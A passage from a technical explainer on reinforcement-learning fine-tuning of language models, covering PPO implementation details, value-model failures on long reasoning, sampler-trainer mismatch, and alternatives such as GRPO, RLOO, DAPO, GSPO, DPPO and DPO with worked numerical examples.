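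The next choice is whether to normalize rewards, usually by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This keeps updates comparable when reward models use different scales, but it can change the objective. The scores of Huang and colleagues' largest reward model had a standard deviation of 1.9. Dividing them by 1.9 and leaving the KL penalty alone has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by 1.9, so two runs with the same nominal $\beta$ may be maximizing different versions of $J$. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a form of reward normalization that keeps the mean led to shorter summaries, which their judge, GPT-3.5, preferred less often. Among summaries of similar length, normalization made little difference to the judge's preferences.

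The evidence on rescaling rewards conflicts. Engstrom and colleagues needed it to reach PPO's best scores on robot tasks, but Zheng and colleagues found that dividing by a running standard deviation didn't help their chat model. They recommend normalizing rewards and then clipping them with a fairly loose limit, because a tight one discards information. If rewards follow a normal distribution, clipping at 0.3 standard deviations gives about three quarters of answers either the minimum or the maximum reward. Their run with that limit looked stable for a while, but its KL divergence and answer length kept rising, which they interpreted as a slow collapse.

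PPO implementations often also normalize advantages. The advantage already combines the reward and the KL penalty, so rescaling it doesn't change the balance between them. Zheng and colleagues found that strictly limiting advantages had similar effects to strictly limiting rewards, and they recommend controlling the rewards.

The reward model learned to score an answer at its end marker, so an answer cut off by the length limit has no meaningful score and needs a separate rule. Huang and colleagues give such answers −1, and they suspect OpenAI did too. This only works if finished answers usually score more than −1. In one of their examples, the supervised model's finished summary scores −3.4, so the policy would have scored higher on that prompt by writing until it hit the limit. Unfinished answers become more frequent if the code also uses the end marker as padding, which is a common bug.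 Supervised training then ignores the marker along with the padding, and the model never learns to stop.

PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, so each token is penalized for its own divergence, and the value model has to predict future penalties as well as the final score. Zheng and colleagues found that a penalty with a weight of 0.05 was critical for long runs, while most other tricks only delayed the collapse. They note that Anthropic had used a weight of 0.001 and seen little effect. Developers who train on checkable rewards sometimes set the weight to zero, because those rewards are harder to exploit.

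Few experiments isolate batch size. The closest test in *VAPO* kept the total at 8,192 answers but drew 16 answers from each of 512 prompts instead of one from each of 8,192. This raised the AIME score from 55% to 60%. There is also little direct evidence on how much extra passes over a batch hurt training as the batch's answers become outdated. Zheng and colleagues tested an extreme case, using the reference model as the old policy throughout the run. They expected serious damage but saw only some fluctuation late in training.

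Huang and colleagues use the traditional clip range of 0.2. They also turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same weights give a token a different probability each time, so the ratios differ from 1 even on the first gradient step, and PPO clips changes that are only noise. *VAPO* keeps the lower limit at 0.8 but raises the upper one from 1.2 to 1.28 to help rare tokens. With a limit of 1.2, the objective gives no incentive to raise a token's probability from 1% to more than 1.2%, but a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Common tokens therefore become more likely relative to rare ones, and the answers become less varied. Without the higher limit, the AIME score fell from 60% to 46%.

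The value model often gets a higher learning rate than the policy because it has to keep up with a changing policy. Published settings vary too much for any one of them to count as standard PPO.

| Recipe | Task | Answers sampled per batch | Answers per gradient step | Policy learning rate | Value learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Chat, 7B | 128 | 32 | 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ |
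| Huang and colleagues | Summaries, 1B to 6.9B | 512 | 512 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Plain PPO in *VAPO* | Mathematics, 32B | 8,192 | 512 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for every model size, and it didn't work well for all of them. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs earned a higher reward than the other runs of that size, even after the KL penalty, but their summaries won less than 20% of the time. These two runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats, and one of the policies had learned to write whole sentences without spaces.

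### Why value models fail on long answers

Default PPO can fail when answers are long. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write out long reasoning before answering competition problems. With default PPO, its answers soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The reward came from a rule that checked only the final answer, so it did not favor short answers. The researchers traced the collapse to the value model.

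A reward model gives low scores to half-finished answers because it was trained to score complete ones. In Huang and colleagues' reproduction, the scores before the end marker were almost always negative. A value model that starts as a copy of the reward model therefore predicts low values early in an answer and higher ones later. Suppose its prediction rises by 0.01 with every token and the final reward continues that rise. With $\lambda=0.95$, a token more than 100 tokens from the end gets an advantage of about +0.20, the tenth from the end gets +0.08, and the last gets +0.01, even though none of these tokens improved the answer. Subtracting the average advantage leaves the early tokens' advantages positive and makes the late ones negative. PPO then makes the early tokens more likely and the late ones less likely, which shortens the answers.

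The second fault comes from $\lambda$. GAE multiplies the final reward's direct weight by $\lambda$ for each token of distance. With $\lambda=0.95$, the weight is 0.6% at a distance of 100 tokens and about $5\times10^{-23}$ at 1,000. Many implementations use the same calculation to produce the value model's training targets. The model's predictions for early tokens are then trained almost entirely on its predictions for later tokens, which may themselves be wrong.

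*VinePPO* (2024) tested value models on mathematical reasoning and found that they often estimated the expected reward poorly and barely beat a random baseline when comparing alternative next steps. VinePPO replaces the value model by completing a partial answer several times and averaging the rewards. It outperformed PPO on two sets of mathematics problems and took as little as a third of the time. However, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, estimate that the extra completions make each training iteration take 4.3 times as much computation as with PPO, so VinePPO saves computation overall only if it needs far fewer iterations.

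### Repairing the value model

Yuan and colleagues keep the value model and fix both faults. Before updating the policy, they sample answers from it and train the value model to predict the answers' rewards. They also use $\lambda=1$ for the value model's targets, so every token's target is the answer's actual reward, and keep $\lambda=0.95$ for the policy's advantages, where noise does more harm. They call this method value-calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO. With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, plain PPO solved 5.6% of AIME problems, PPO with only the pretrained value model solved 29.4%, and VC-PPO solved 41.9%.

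The gain from 29.4% to 41.9% may not measure the effect of discounted value targets. Three of the four scores for the version without separate settings match those of a run that used $\lambda=1$ for both the value model and the policy. If the two are the same run, the gain came from less noisy policy advantages. Value pretraining also has to stop at the right point. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150, by which point the value model may have started to overfit.

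*VAPO* adds five more changes and removes each of the seven in turn.

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5% |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11% |
| Without separate $\lambda$ for policy and value model | 33% |
| Without a $\lambda$ that depends on length | 45% |
| Without the higher upper clip limit | 46% |
| Without equal weight for every token in the batch | 53% |
| Without extra imitation of correct answers | 54% |
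| Without several answers per prompt | 55% |
| Full VAPO | 60% |

Three runs of the full recipe all peaked at 60% or 61%. *VAPO* doesn't report repeated runs for the versions with a part removed, so the smallest differences are less certain than the collapse without value pretraining.

The length-dependent setting is $\lambda=1-1/(0.05\,l)$ for an answer of $l$ tokens, which gives 0.8 for 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. The weights in GAE sum to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, so each advantage effectively covers the next 5% of the answer's length. With a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95, it covers about 20 tokens regardless of length. Even with the length-dependent $\lambda$, the final reward's direct weight on the first token of any long answer is only about $e^{-20}$, or two in a billion. The advantages of early tokens therefore still depend almost entirely on the value model, which may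 be why pretraining it matters so much.

### Generative critics

Shan and colleagues argue that ordinary value models have a deeper problem, because they must produce each estimate in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Judging a half-finished proof can take many consecutive steps of reasoning, which a larger network of the same kind doesn't necessarily provide. To test this, they froze an 8-billion-parameter policy and trained value models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, with ten seeds for each size. The error hardly changed with size but varied sharply between seeds.

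The generative critic is a language model that predicts the chance of success after each segment of about 120 tokens in the policy's answer. It reads the problem and the partial solution, along with the policy's size and recent success rate. It then writes about 300 tokens of analysis and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10. Dividing this number by 10 gives the predicted chance of success, and PPO calculates advantages from these predictions in the usual way.

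The critic also learns by reinforcement learning. If the final reward is $r$ and the critic predicts $v$, its own reward is $1-(r-v)^2$, which is highest on average when $v$ equals the expected final reward. For example, if the true chance of success is 30%, the critic's average reward is 0.79 for predicting 0.3, 0.75 for predicting 0.5, and 0.70 for predicting 0. Training starts with imitation of analyses written by GPT-5, continues with a frozen policy, and then alternates between updating the policy and the critic.

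The middle stage matters most. GPT-5's predictions had a mean squared error of 0.129. The critic's error was 0.137 after it learned to imitate GPT-5, and training on real outcomes cut it to 0.051. GPT-5 is much better at math than the policy, but its predictions don't account for which mistakes this policy tends to make. The trained critic was also better at choosing the best of several next segments.

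| Candidates | Random choice | Ordinary value model | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

The ordinary value models in this test had already been pretrained on actual outcomes, so VC-PPO's repairs leave plenty of room for improvement. The generative critic is still wrong about two times in three with eight candidates, and training with it takes about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as PPO. The policy trained with it scored slightly higher than VC-PPO's on mathematics in a single run. The PPO baseline may have been weaker than necessary, because the only $\lambda$ that Shan and colleagues list for training is 1. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, a policy $\lambda$ of 1 gave 29.4% on AIME, compared with 41.3% at 0.95 and 41.9% at 0.99.

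### Differences between the sampler and the trainer

Most large training runs use one program to generate answers and another to compute gradients. The sampler, often vLLM or SGLang, is optimized for speed, and it rounds its calculations differently from the trainer. The two programs can therefore give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures the gap at each sampled token as

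$$\delta_t=\log\pi_{\text{trainer}}(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_{\text{sampler}}(a_t\mid s_t),$$

which should be zero. (This $\delta_t$ has nothing to do with the surprise in GAE.) Small gaps can add up over a long answer. If the average gap is 0.001 nats over 2,000 tokens, the trainer considers the whole answer 7.4 times as likely as the sampler did.

PPO's usual ratio doesn't correct this mismatch when the trainer computes both probabilities. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the change due to training from the gap between the programs. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.10, the trainer gave it 0.12 with the same weights, and an update has since raised that to 0.15. PPO's ratio is 0.15/0.12, or 1.25, and the mismatch ratio is 0.12/0.10, or 1.2. *QaRL* (2026) multiplies the PPO update by the mismatch ratio, which here makes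 up for the sampler choosing the token less often than the trainer would have.

Truncated importance sampling caps the ratios so that a few tokens with very large ones don't dominate an update. It corrects for the mismatch in each token's probability given the text before it, but not for the mismatch in the probability of that earlier text. *P1-VL* (2026), a paper on physics olympiad problems, rejects whole answers when the geometric mean of their token ratios is too high. Using the mean keeps answers from being rejected just because they are long.

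The sampler may also be using old weights. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the rounding gap stays roughly constant during training, while the gap from old weights changes with each update. The best correction depends on which gap is larger. Score centering worked best on its own when the sampler used low-precision weights. When the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, score centering alone performed worse, and training also needed importance sampling.

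Developers can also shrink the rounding gap itself by training in the FP16 number format, computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision, or using code whose results don't depend on which requests run together. In models that send each token to a few specialized subnetworks, the trainer can reuse the sampler's choice of subnetworks. Most of these fixes would help other online algorithms too, so if a comparison applies them to only one algorithm, their benefit will look like an advantage of that algorithm.

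### Warning signs

A PPO run can fail even while its rewards rise and its loss curves stay smooth. This happened in Zheng and colleagues' plain PPO runs, where people and GPT-4 saw no matching improvement in the answers. The collapse was visible in KL divergence, answer length and perplexity (how unpredictable the text is). The failing policy wrote longer and more formulaic answers.

These measures need interpretation. Longer answers can be a good sign in mathematics, where they often contain more reasoning, and *VAPO* ended with lower entropy (less varied token choices) than a rival it outscored. A value model may predict reward better than a single constant does because it recognizes hard prompts, yet still fail to distinguish good steps from bad ones. A stricter test is whether it predicts reward better than the average reward of several answers to the same prompt does.

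| Warning sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence jumps | The policy is exploiting the reward model, or updates are too large | Read the highest-scoring answers; repeat from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate, then with a higher $\beta$ |
| Entropy collapses | The upper clip limit holds back rare tokens, or the KL penalty is too weak | Count the distinct answers to one prompt; try an upper limit of 1.28 |
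| The clip blocks many tokens' updates | The learning rate is too high or there are too many steps per batch; on the first step, dropout or a sampler mismatch | Confirm that every ratio is 1 before the first update; measure the gap between sampler and trainer |
| Value error is no better than a constant's | The value model had too little pretraining, or its targets use a $\lambda$ below 1 on long answers | Compare it with each prompt's average reward; retrain it on actual outcomes with the policy frozen |
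| Answers keep getting longer | The reward model overrates length, or the policy hasn't learned to stop | Compare quality at equal length; count answers without an end marker |
| Answers suddenly get shorter | The value model undervalues unfinished answers | Plot the average advantage against token position |

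## The alternatives, and which part of PPO each one changes

Names are a poor guide to how PPO's alternatives differ. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, count GRPO as a version of PPO because it keeps the clipped ratio, while many other papers present it as a rival. It is more useful to write down the update that nearly all these methods share and see which part each one changes:

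$$g=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t w_t\,\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

PPO calculates the advantage $\hat A_t$ with a value model, whereas REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO use only the rewards of sampled answers. DAPO, GSPO, CISPO and DPPO change the weight $w_t$, which accounts for how much the policy has changed since it generated the answer. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and best-of-n training replace the reward-based update with a form of supervised learning, and evolution strategies don't use the formula.

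Most of these choices are independent. For example, someone could combine PPO's value model with CISPO's weights. Changing one part at a time is therefore more informative than comparing named algorithms.

### Baselines without a value model

REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm from 1992, treats the whole answer as one action. Every token gets the same advantage, which is the answer's reward minus a baseline. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied it to RLHF with the average of all rewards so far as the baseline. This baseline doesn't account for how hard each prompt is. If correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0 and the average is 0.5, nine in ten answers get −0.5 on a problem the policy solves one time in ten, and nine in ten get +0.5 on a problem it solves nine times in ten. These answers are typical for their problems, so most of each update is noise that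 only averages out over many samples.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several answers to each prompt. The baseline for each answer is the average reward of the others. Because the baseline leaves out the answer's own reward, it doesn't depend on that answer, and the gradient estimate is still correct on average.

DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward of the group, including that answer, and divides by the group's standard deviation. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division. If the policy writes four answers to a math problem and only the first is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and subtracting the average leaves 0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each of the others.

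| Method | Calculation for the correct answer | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, running average of 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| RLOO | 1 − 0 | 1 | −0.33 |
| GRPO | (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1 − 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

The GRPO figures use the population standard deviation, as Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) do in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. Code that uses the sample standard deviation gives 1.5 and −0.5 instead.

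For this one prompt, the advantages in RLOO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO differ only in scale, since the correct answer's advantage is three times as large in magnitude as a wrong one's in all three. Lambert shows that RLOO's advantages equal Dr. GRPO's multiplied by $G/(G-1)$ for a group of $G$ answers, which is 4/3 here. That factor is the same for every prompt, so changing the learning rate can compensate for it.

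GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt, which changes how much each prompt counts. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. If half of them are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the division doubles the advantages. If only one is correct, the standard deviation is 0.124 and the division multiplies them by about eight. Compared with Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, GRPO therefore increases the second question's weight relative to the first by a factor of about four. This may help when a rare success on a hard problem is worth learning from, but a question with 63 correct answers and one failure gets the same extra weight.

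With learned rewards, the division can also turn small errors in the reward model into full-sized updates. Suppose a reward model gives four answers scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03, which are too close to mean much. GRPO gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as it would for scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. GRPO also normally adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, so the division doesn't rescale the penalty. Relative to the original scores, the penalty is then about 100 times weaker for the answers scored 2.00 to 2.03 than for answers scored 0 to 3.

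When all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, apart from any KL penalty. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, this happens to 66% of groups of four, 19% of groups of 16 and 0.1% of groups of 64. A value model that predicted 0.1 would still give four failed answers a small negative advantage. DAPO, ByteDance's modified GRPO, discards prompts whose answers all have the same reward and keeps sampling until the batch is full. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) similarly collects answers with nonzero advantages in a buffer and updates the policy only when it has enough. Both methods generate answers that they throw away, so a fair comparison has to include the computation used for those answers. Reward models rarely give exact ties, so equal rewards are mainly a problem with checkable rewards.

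All these methods give up separate credit for individual tokens. If one wrong sign spoils a solution of 1,000 tokens, GRPO gives all 1,000 the same negative advantage, including hundreds that belonged to correct steps. This adds noise but no bias, because tokens that are equally common in correct and wrong answers get positive and negative advantages that cancel out over enough samples. A good value model could find the wrong sign with fewer samples. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a version of GRPO that restores some of this credit by using a reward model that scores each step of the reasoning. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for the steps that end at or after it. This version did better than ordinary GRPO in a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but it needs a reward model that can judge single steps.

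Ahmadian and colleagues argue that RLHF doesn't need token-level credit because a language model that has already learned to write concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, which keeps the noise in the gradient low. They tested this by varying $\lambda$ in PPO on a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The reward was highest at $\lambda=1$, which relies least on the value model's predictions, and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased. REINFORCE without a value model did at least as well as PPO with $\lambda=1$ and no clipping. But the trained chat models' answers averaged only 17 to 104 tokens. On long mathematical reasoning, Yuan and colleagues found that a policy $\lambda$ of 0.99 worked much better than 1. The argument is therefore strongest for short answers, and it may fail for long ones if the value model is good enough.

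### What dropping the value model saves, and a change in the KL penalty

With a learned reward and a KL penalty, PPO keeps four models in memory, while RLOO and GRPO keep three because they don't use a value model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that the value model is typically as large as the policy. Counting models understates the saving, because the value model is trained, and a model in training takes much more memory than a frozen one. In a common setup, a model in training takes about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and the optimizer's running averages, and a frozen model takes 2. If all the models have 7 billion parameters, PPO needs about 252 gigabytes before it stores any intermediate calculations, and RLOO or GRPO needs about 140.

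DeepSeek has used GRPO with learned reward models since the original experiments, although the method is best known from reasoning models. DeepSeek later used it to train DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, and reports that this aligned the model more closely with human preferences and improved its benchmark scores.

The original GRPO run also made just one update after each round of sampling, so the clip that GRPO inherited from PPO had essentially no effect. In practice, the run was REINFORCE with a normalized group baseline and a different KL penalty.

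That penalty is easy to overlook. At each token, *DeepSeekMath* estimates the KL divergence as

$$u-\log u-1,\qquad u=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

This number is never negative, and over the policy's own samples it averages to the right KL divergence, but its gradient doesn't average to the gradient of that divergence. Differentiating gives $(1-u)\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. The part with 1 averages to zero, and the part with $u$ averages to $-\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)$, which is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. When the answers come from the current policy, GRPO's standard loss therefore applies the reversed penalty that lost 5% of the attainable gain in the earlier three-answer example. A GRPO run and a PPO run with the same $\beta$ maximize different objectives, even before GRPO divides by the standard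 deviation. Putting the penalty in the reward, as RLOO does, avoids the problem. Many developers who train reasoning models avoid it too, because they leave out the penalty. Wolfe, in *GRPO++*, explains that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning may have to move far from where it started.

### Limits on how far an update can go

The gradient of $\rho_t\hat A_t$ is $\rho_t\hat A_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so PPO's weight $w_t$ is the ratio $\rho_t$ until the clip takes effect and zero afterwards. The clip limits updates to rare tokens most, including those that begin a crucial step of reasoning.

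DAPO makes the smallest change, which is the same higher upper limit of 1.28 that *VAPO* uses.

Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (CISPO), from the company MiniMax, caps the weight but never sets it to zero. If a token's ratio is 3 and the cap is 1.28, CISPO uses 1.28. It treats this number as a constant and differentiates only $\log\pi_\theta$, so every token keeps a gradient. Qi and colleagues criticize CISPO because it keeps applying this gradient no matter how far the policy has already moved.

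Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) uses one ratio for a whole answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens:

$$\rho(y)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose one token in a good answer of 1,000 has become three times as likely and the others haven't changed. PPO drops that token, while GSPO calculates a ratio of 1.001 and keeps the whole answer. GSPO needs a much narrower range than PPO, because a mean ratio of 1.2 over 1,000 tokens would make the answer $e^{182}$ times as likely as before. But an answer beyond the limit loses its entire gradient, including the parts that hardly changed. Lambert points out that GSPO and CISPO both come from organizations that train very large models made of many specialized subnetworks, in which token ratios are unstable. The benefits of these methods may be hard to see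 in small academic experiments.

Qi and colleagues make a more basic objection to PPO's limit. The theory behind it guarantees improvement when the total variation between the old and new policies is small, where total variation is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Half the average of $|\rho_t-1|$ over many sampled tokens equals this distance, but PPO checks only one token's ratio at a time. If a good token goes from 0.001 to 0.003, its ratio is 3 and PPO clips it, although only 0.002 of the probability has moved. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a bad token goes from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.81, just inside the limit, so PPO keeps pushing it down even though 0.19 of the probability has moved, 95 times as much as for the good token.

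Their alternative, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), keeps the ratio as the weight but sets it to zero when the policy has moved too far from the old policy and the update would move it further. In the simplest version, the distance is the change in the sampled token's probability, $|\pi_\theta(a_t)-\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t)|$. The next table gives the weights for three tokens, with a limit of 0.1 on this distance for DPPO and the same ratio range, 0.8 to 1.28, for DAPO and CISPO.

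| Change in probability | Advantage | PPO | DAPO | CISPO | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.003 | positive | 0 | 0 | 1.28 | 3 |
| 0.50 to 0.62 | positive | 0 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0 |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | negative | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |

The simple version can miss shifts in probability between tokens that the policy didn't sample. Qi and colleagues also tried a version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens, and it performed about the same. DPPO also lets rare tokens become much more likely very quickly, which may be a larger weakness. With a limit of 0.1, a token's probability could go from 0.0001 to 0.05 in one batch, a 500-fold increase. That is useful if the token starts a correct argument, but with a faulty reward model it could start a trick that earns undeserved reward.

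Qi and colleagues tested which updates cause training to collapse, using 1,460 math problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve sometimes. With a stable algorithm, the model should eventually learn to solve nearly all of them. Training collapsed with CISPO and with a policy gradient that had no limit. The researchers then blocked only updates that would further reduce a token's probability after it had already fallen by at least 0.5. This prevented the collapse, although such updates never made up more than about 0.5% of the total. Loosening the threshold to 0.8 did not prevent it.

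These results suggest that the danger comes mainly from penalizing tokens to which the model assigned high probability. Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) also treats good and bad answers differently. It applies no ratio to answers with positive rewards. For answers with negative rewards, it caps the ratio of the whole answer at 1. As a bad answer becomes less likely, its ratio shrinks, which weakens the update against it.

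Qi and colleagues also examined DAPO's choice to loosen only the upper limit. Starting from DAPO's range, they removed one or both limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing the upper limit kept the answers varied but hardly sped up learning. Removing the lower limit sped up learning at first, but then the answers became less varied and the reward fell. Removing both worked best. In *VAPO*, by contrast, raising the upper limit accounted for a large part of the final score. The experiments used different models and started from different limits, so both results could be correct.

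DPPO measures each change in probability from the value the sampler used. Much open-source code has the trainer recalculate that value first. When Qi and colleagues measured changes from the recalculated value, training collapsed even with DPPO. Skipping the recalculation also reduces training compute by about 25%.

The way these methods limit updates matters only if the policy changes between sampling an answer and learning from it, or if the sampler and trainer compute different probabilities for the same answer. Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO clipped less than 5% of the loss in their RLHF runs, and that removing the clip slightly improved the reward. With one update per batch and identical probabilities in the sampler and trainer, PPO, DAPO, CISPO and DPPO make exactly the same update from the same advantages. Comparisons of these methods' limits therefore have to report how many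 updates each batch gets and how old the samples are.

### Averaging over tokens or over answers

A batch contains answers of different lengths, and the algorithm has to combine their tokens into one loss. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens within each answer and then over the answers. In the earlier four-answer example, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, so each token gets a push of −0.0058 if the answer has 100 tokens and −0.00058 if it has 1,000. Because the push per token is weaker in long wrong answers, the policy can learn to write longer answers when it is wrong. Wolfe lists excessive length, especially in wrong answers, among the known problems of GRPO.

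DAPO gives every token in the batch equal weight, so longer answers have more total influence. Dr. GRPO divides each answer's sum by the same constant, the maximum length. This also gives all tokens equal weight, but that weight doesn't depend on the other answers in the batch. Lambert warns that the difference can disappear or reverse if the code splits a batch into several parts and adds up their gradients. Two programs that both implement GRPO may therefore favor different answer lengths.

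### DPO, offline and online

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the reward model and the sampling. It starts from the earlier formula for an answer's reward in terms of the closed-form optimum, $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out when one reward is subtracted from another. The Bradley-Terry model needs only this difference. Putting the trained policy in place of $\pi^*$ gives the difference in rewards that the policy implies,

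$$h_\theta=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

where $y_w$ is the answer people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. DPO then minimizes

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(h_\theta),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the reward model's training loss with $h_\theta$ in place of the difference in scores, so training the policy on preferences becomes an ordinary classification problem.

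When $\beta=0.1$, even large changes in the policy's probabilities change $h_\theta$ only slightly. A policy that has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one implies a difference of 0.14 points, or a 53% chance that a person chooses the preferred answer. To imply a one-point difference, the policy must raise the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

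The derivation leads to $\pi^*$ only if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the network can represent the optimum, and the pairs cover the answers that the policy could give. Real datasets fall well short of that coverage. The loss depends only on the ratio between two answers' probabilities, so it doesn't change if both fall by half. The lost probability then goes to answers outside the pair, which people may never have judged. Each pair also usually has only one label, so the loss keeps falling as $h_\theta$ grows, even beyond the true difference in rewards.

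Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, go further and claim to prove that DPO's target is not $\pi^*$. That can't be true under the three ideal conditions with unlimited data, because the loss is then lowest when the policy implies the correct choice probability for every pair, and only $\pi^*$ does. Their result presumably depends on other assumptions about how the pairs arise, but it's a reasonable warning against assuming that DPO and PPO lead to the same policy on real data.

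Standard DPO is an offline method. It trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, often written by the supervised model, and never on answers the policy writes during training. Online DPO samples two new answers from the current policy, uses a reward model or another judge to pick the better one, and applies the same loss. It still doesn't need a value model, but it loses much of DPO's simplicity because it again requires sampling and a source of judgments.

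Online DPO is closer to RLOO than to its offline version. For two fresh answers, let $\Delta r$ be the difference in their reward-model scores and $h$ the difference that the policy implies. Suppose the judge picks the winner at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. The average updates are then

$$\text{RLOO:}\quad \tfrac12(\Delta r-h)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_2)\big]$$

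$$\text{online DPO:}\quad \beta\,\big(\sigma(\Delta r)-\sigma(h)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_2)\big].$$

RLOO and online DPO push in the same direction, and both stop at the optimum, where $h=\Delta r$. They differ in how strongly they respond to large reward differences. At the start of training, when $h=0$, RLOO pushes more than three times as hard for a difference of 10 points as for one of 3, while online DPO pushes only about 10% harder. One wildly overrated answer therefore influences an online DPO update less than an RLOO update. However, if the higher-scoring answer is always labelled the winner, which is simpler to program, online DPO no longer has a stopping point, just as offline DPO has none with one label per pair.

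### Best-of-n training and evolution strategies

Best-of-n training teaches the policy to imitate the answers that best-of-n sampling picks. One version is RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning). If four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, RAFT makes the first more likely and ignores the others, whereas RLOO also makes the others less likely. Rejection sampling fine-tuning, a related method for checkable rewards, keeps every correct answer and weights them equally. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that RAFT depends entirely on identifying the best answer, so reward model errors do more harm when they change which answer ranks first.

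If the imitation were perfect, one round with four answers would turn the reference model into its own best-of-4 policy. A second round would pick the best of four answers, each already the best of four, which makes a best-of-16 policy. The policy moves further from the reference model with every round, so the developer has to decide when to stop. Some versions include a KL penalty in the ranking, but they still train the policy to imitate the top-ranked answer, however far the policy has moved.

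*DeepSeekMath* compared an offline version of rejection sampling, in which all the answers came from the supervised model, with an online version that sampled from the current policy. The two did about equally well early in training, when the policies were still similar, but the online version did clearly better later. Since both used the same kind of update, this is evidence that fresh samples are useful in themselves. The tests used a 1.3-billion-parameter model on two math benchmarks.

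*DeepSeekMath* also describes an iterative form of GRPO. After each round, DeepSeek retrained the reward model on the policy's new answers, mixed in 10% of older data, and made the current policy the new reference model. Replacing the reference model changes the objective. If the reward model stayed the same, two perfectly optimized rounds would reach the optimum for half the original $\beta$, so the final policy can end up much further from the original reference model than it would after one round with the same $\beta$.

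Evolution strategies remove backpropagation. The algorithm makes $N$ copies of the model, adds a different random change $\epsilon_i$ to the weights of each, and measures how much reward each copy earns. It subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation to get $z_i$, then updates the original weights:

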